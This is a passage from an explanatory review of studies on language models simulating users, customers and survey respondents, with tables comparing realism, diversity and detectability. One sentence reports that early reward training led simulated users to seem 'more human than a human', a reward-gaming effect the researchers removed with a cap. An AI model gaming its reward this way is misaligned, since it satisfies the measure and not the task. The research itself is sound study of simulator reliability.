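| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |

The top row compares separate groups of people with each other, so it serves the same purpose as self-consistency in PRISM-X. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator but scored nearly 17 points below that row. Newer GPT models tended to score higher, but in other families more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

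Simulated customers were too polite, gave their details too early and rarely complained, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded with real customers 63.6% of the time, and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers were also more generous raters. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

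The index's behaviour scores compare averages, so they miss differences between customers. A simulator that was polite in exactly 15.3% of every customer's messages would get full marks for politeness, although some real customers are always polite and others never are. The people in the study were also acting out written instructions, so it covers how customers behave but provides little information about what each of them prefers.

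### Good rankings from an unrealistic searcher

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) simulates a user who searches for information by asking a system a series of questions, and who judges how satisfying the retrieved passages are. The researchers used these judgements to rank 12 search systems, then compared the ranking with one based on relevance judgements from NIST, the American standards institute.

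Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.66 on the 2023 test collection and 0.91 on those for 2024 and 2025. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so 0.91 means that about 63 pairs were in the right order. The values are this high partly because the systems differ widely in quality. For the six closest in quality, $\tau$ fell to 0.33 on the 2023 collection, which could be due to chance.

Removing the persona did no harm: in repeated scoring of the 2023 systems, $\tau$ was 0.72 with it and 0.79 without. Whether a passage answers a question is nearly a matter of fact, so a capable model can judge it for anyone. This helps explain why AutoSim's judgements agree so well with the human standard while GPT-4o's judgements in PRISM-X, which depended on one person's taste, do not.

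The same simulated user imitated real searchers poorly. Its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real ones, and spelled out what people usually leave unsaid. On the difficult 2024 collection, the human-written queries found nothing relevant in 86% of cases. In 57% of those cases, the simulated user's query found a relevant passage. A company testing its search engine this way would miss many of the failures its customers experience, even though the simulation ranked search engines correctly.

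Shorter messages alone did not solve the problem. On a scale of retrieval quality from 0 to 1, the human queries averaged only 0.016. The default simulated user overestimated this by 0.136, and a version told to write tersely overestimated it by 0.087. The organisers of the test collection wrote the human queries, so these are a stand-in for the queries of ordinary searchers.

### Whether a more detailed persona helps

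Describing the person more fully is an obvious way to try to improve a poor simulation. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tried this in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, using 29 preference tests that companies had run on designs for websites, apps and similar products. In these tests, 2,073 people chose between designs in 78 tasks.

In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 read a description of the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personality types, and wrote 20 people's answers at a time. The simulated choices differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of tasks, and the most popular design was the same in only 53%. The detailed description made practically no difference, since the choices differed in 46% of tasks when the researchers removed the details and left featureless personas.

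GPT-4.1 did much worse when it was given one person at a time, as is done for most preference datasets. The simulated choices differed from the real ones in 91% of tasks, because nearly every persona picked the same design. Kuric and colleagues measured the variety of choices with entropy, rescaled so that 1 means an even split. With two designs, their average entropies correspond to the following splits.

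| Who chose | Entropy | Equivalent split between two designs |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.86 | 72 to 28 |
| GPT-4.1, whole audience at once | 0.93 | 65 to 35 |
| GPT-4.1, one persona at a time | 0.28 | 95 to 5 |

A likely reason is that a model asked about one person gives the answer it finds most probable. If it estimates that 60% of people prefer the blue design, and the personas contain nothing relevant to colour, it can pick blue for every persona. When asked for 20 answers at once, it is more likely to give a mixture.

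The study tested the removal of detail only for descriptions of whole audiences, and it compared groups, so it can't show whether detail helps to predict an individual's choice. Judging a visual design also differs from judging a chatbot's answer. Still, other results are consistent with the study's findings. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on their own findings about real customers, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial on 50 tasks.

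### Different personas, similar answers

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, looked for where persona detail gets lost. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured how well the simulated points filled the region occupied by people. For a real respondent $x_j$, let $r_k(x_j)$ be the distance to their $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and $X_g$ the set of simulated personas. Coverage is the share of the $N_h$ real respondents who have at least one persona within that distance:

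$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{dist}(x_j, X_g) \le r_k(x_j)\big]$$

They also estimated the number of independent directions in which the answers vary, and how many of the five answer options a population effectively uses. This effective number is $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of personas that choose option $c$. It is 5 when all options are equally popular and 1 when everyone gives the same answer.

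| Population | Coverage | Independent directions | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that vary in far fewer ways than people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, produced plenty of variety, but almost none of it resembled real respondents. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage slowly, and it stayed well below that of a human sample of the same size. Adding personas therefore doesn't solve the problem if the model playing them doesn't reflect most of the differences between them.

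When the personas introduced themselves, they mentioned their gender in 89% of cases and their country in 86%, but their age in only 30% and their social class in 23%. In 17 of 131 moral scenarios, all 1,144 personas played by Qwen3 4B gave the same answer.

Following a persona more closely brought a different problem because models exaggerated the differences in personality. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of every personality trait. The researchers measured the gap between high and low personas in standard deviations, and psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge". Every model that followed the assigned levels closely produced an average gap of more than 6, so large that the two groups don't overlap, and Qwen3 32B reached 13.7.

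Some of this may come from the study's design. If a third of the personas are explicitly "high" on a trait and a third "low", their answers will form clusters that a random sample of people's wouldn't. But the prompt doesn't require all the high personas to answer almost identically, and a gap of 13.7 standard deviations is possible only if they do. The study included no leading commercial model, so newer systems may be better.

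CoSER-Llama is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on literary characters to improve its role-play. This training reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the model chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. Yet it was the most varied of all the models on moral questions, so variety on one task does not guarantee variety on another.

### Training simulated users on human messages

Literary characters are a poor substitute for users, so several projects train simulated users on text that people wrote to chatbots or posted online. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared this approach with better prompting. For each method, they trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 means that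 the classifier does no better than chance.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.88 |
| Best prompt | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained further to fool the classifier | 0.42–0.50 |

No prompt came close to 0.5, not even one with real messages as examples. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, was enough, and the extra training against the classifier made no clear difference. The fine-tuned user also estimated retrieval quality much more accurately. Its error on the difficult collection was 0.014, which could be due to chance, and its queries usually failed where people's did.

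Three annotators who read whole conversations each recognised the default simulated user in at least 28 of 30 cases. They recognised the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11 cases, fewer than the 15 or so expected from guessing. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't distinguish the fine-tuned simulated user from a real one. But an annotator who was right only 4 times in 30 probably noticed a difference and misread it, because the simulated messages looked more human than the real ones.

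Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, tried to imitate particular people, whereas AutoSim imitates searchers in general. They argue that training a model to copy someone's wording teaches it the person's habits, such as frequent emojis, but not their opinions. Their model, based on Qwen3 8B, first describes the user's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating, then writes a response as that user. During training, a language-model judge scores both the description and the response against what the person really wrote, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards higher scores.

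They tested it on six collections of real text, with 26,000 users and 216,000 responses in all. A judge scored how well each generated response matched the content of the real one.

| Method | All six collections | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no training | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on responses only | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 | 6.1 |

HumanLM beat the best alternative on each collection by an average of 16.3%, but those alternatives had very low scores. The gain was smallest, at 4.3%, for conversations with chatbots, the setting closest to a preference dataset. Those conversations lacked reliable user identifiers, so the model had no user profile. Plain fine-tuning on people's responses, which worked so well for style in AutoSim, scored only 6.5 out of 100 overall, lower than the model scored without training. The resulting messages sounded like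 the user but often took the opposite position.

People rated the simulated replies more generously than the judge did. In a further test, 111 participants wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with replies from three simulators that had been given a short profile of the participant. HumanLM's reply was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for untrained Qwen3 8B, and its average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives conflicting figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who found the reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.

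The improvement doesn't necessarily carry over to other settings. Zhou and colleagues tested the HumanLM version trained on Reddit opinions as a simulated customer, a role its training had not covered. It scored 46.9 on their index, compared with 71.2 for GPT-4o with no special training. They attribute the lower score to difficulty in following complex role-play instructions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object to training a simulated user to match one particular response, since the same person could have said many other things. Their reward depends on whether a response could pass for the user's own. A language-model judge reads the user's earlier messages, a real response and a generated one, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the generated one seems more human). The reward is

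$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 removes any incentive to seem more human than a human, which the researchers had seen happen in early trials.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B in this way on PRISM conversations and, separately, on Reddit discussions. Then 360 people read a user's history and guessed which of two responses the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the generated one, so 50% means they couldn't tell the two apart.

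| Training | PRISM conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

On PRISM conversations, people again mistook the simulated user for the real one more than half the time, but its messages had little content in common with the real users' messages. One version of the model scored 4.7% for similarity on PRISM and 3.3% on Reddit. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody could guess which new subject a person will raise next.

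Wang and colleagues also compared giving the model a person's earlier messages with giving it a persona written from those messages. The responses sounded equally human in both cases, but their content was closer to the person's real responses when the model had the messages themselves. The persona seems to preserve a person's manner better than the things they would say.

These projects mainly improve what simulated users write. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not change the judging part of AutoSim, and neither HumanLM nor the model trained with Turing rewards had to choose between two answers on a user's behalf, the task that produces a preference label. PRISM-X would allow a direct test because Kirk and colleagues have released both the human and the simulated rankings. Wang and colleagues kept 128 PRISM users out of their training data. For any of them who returned two years later, researchers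 could have the trained model rank the same four conversations and check whether its score is closer to the participants' own 0.57 than GPT-4o's 0.22 is.
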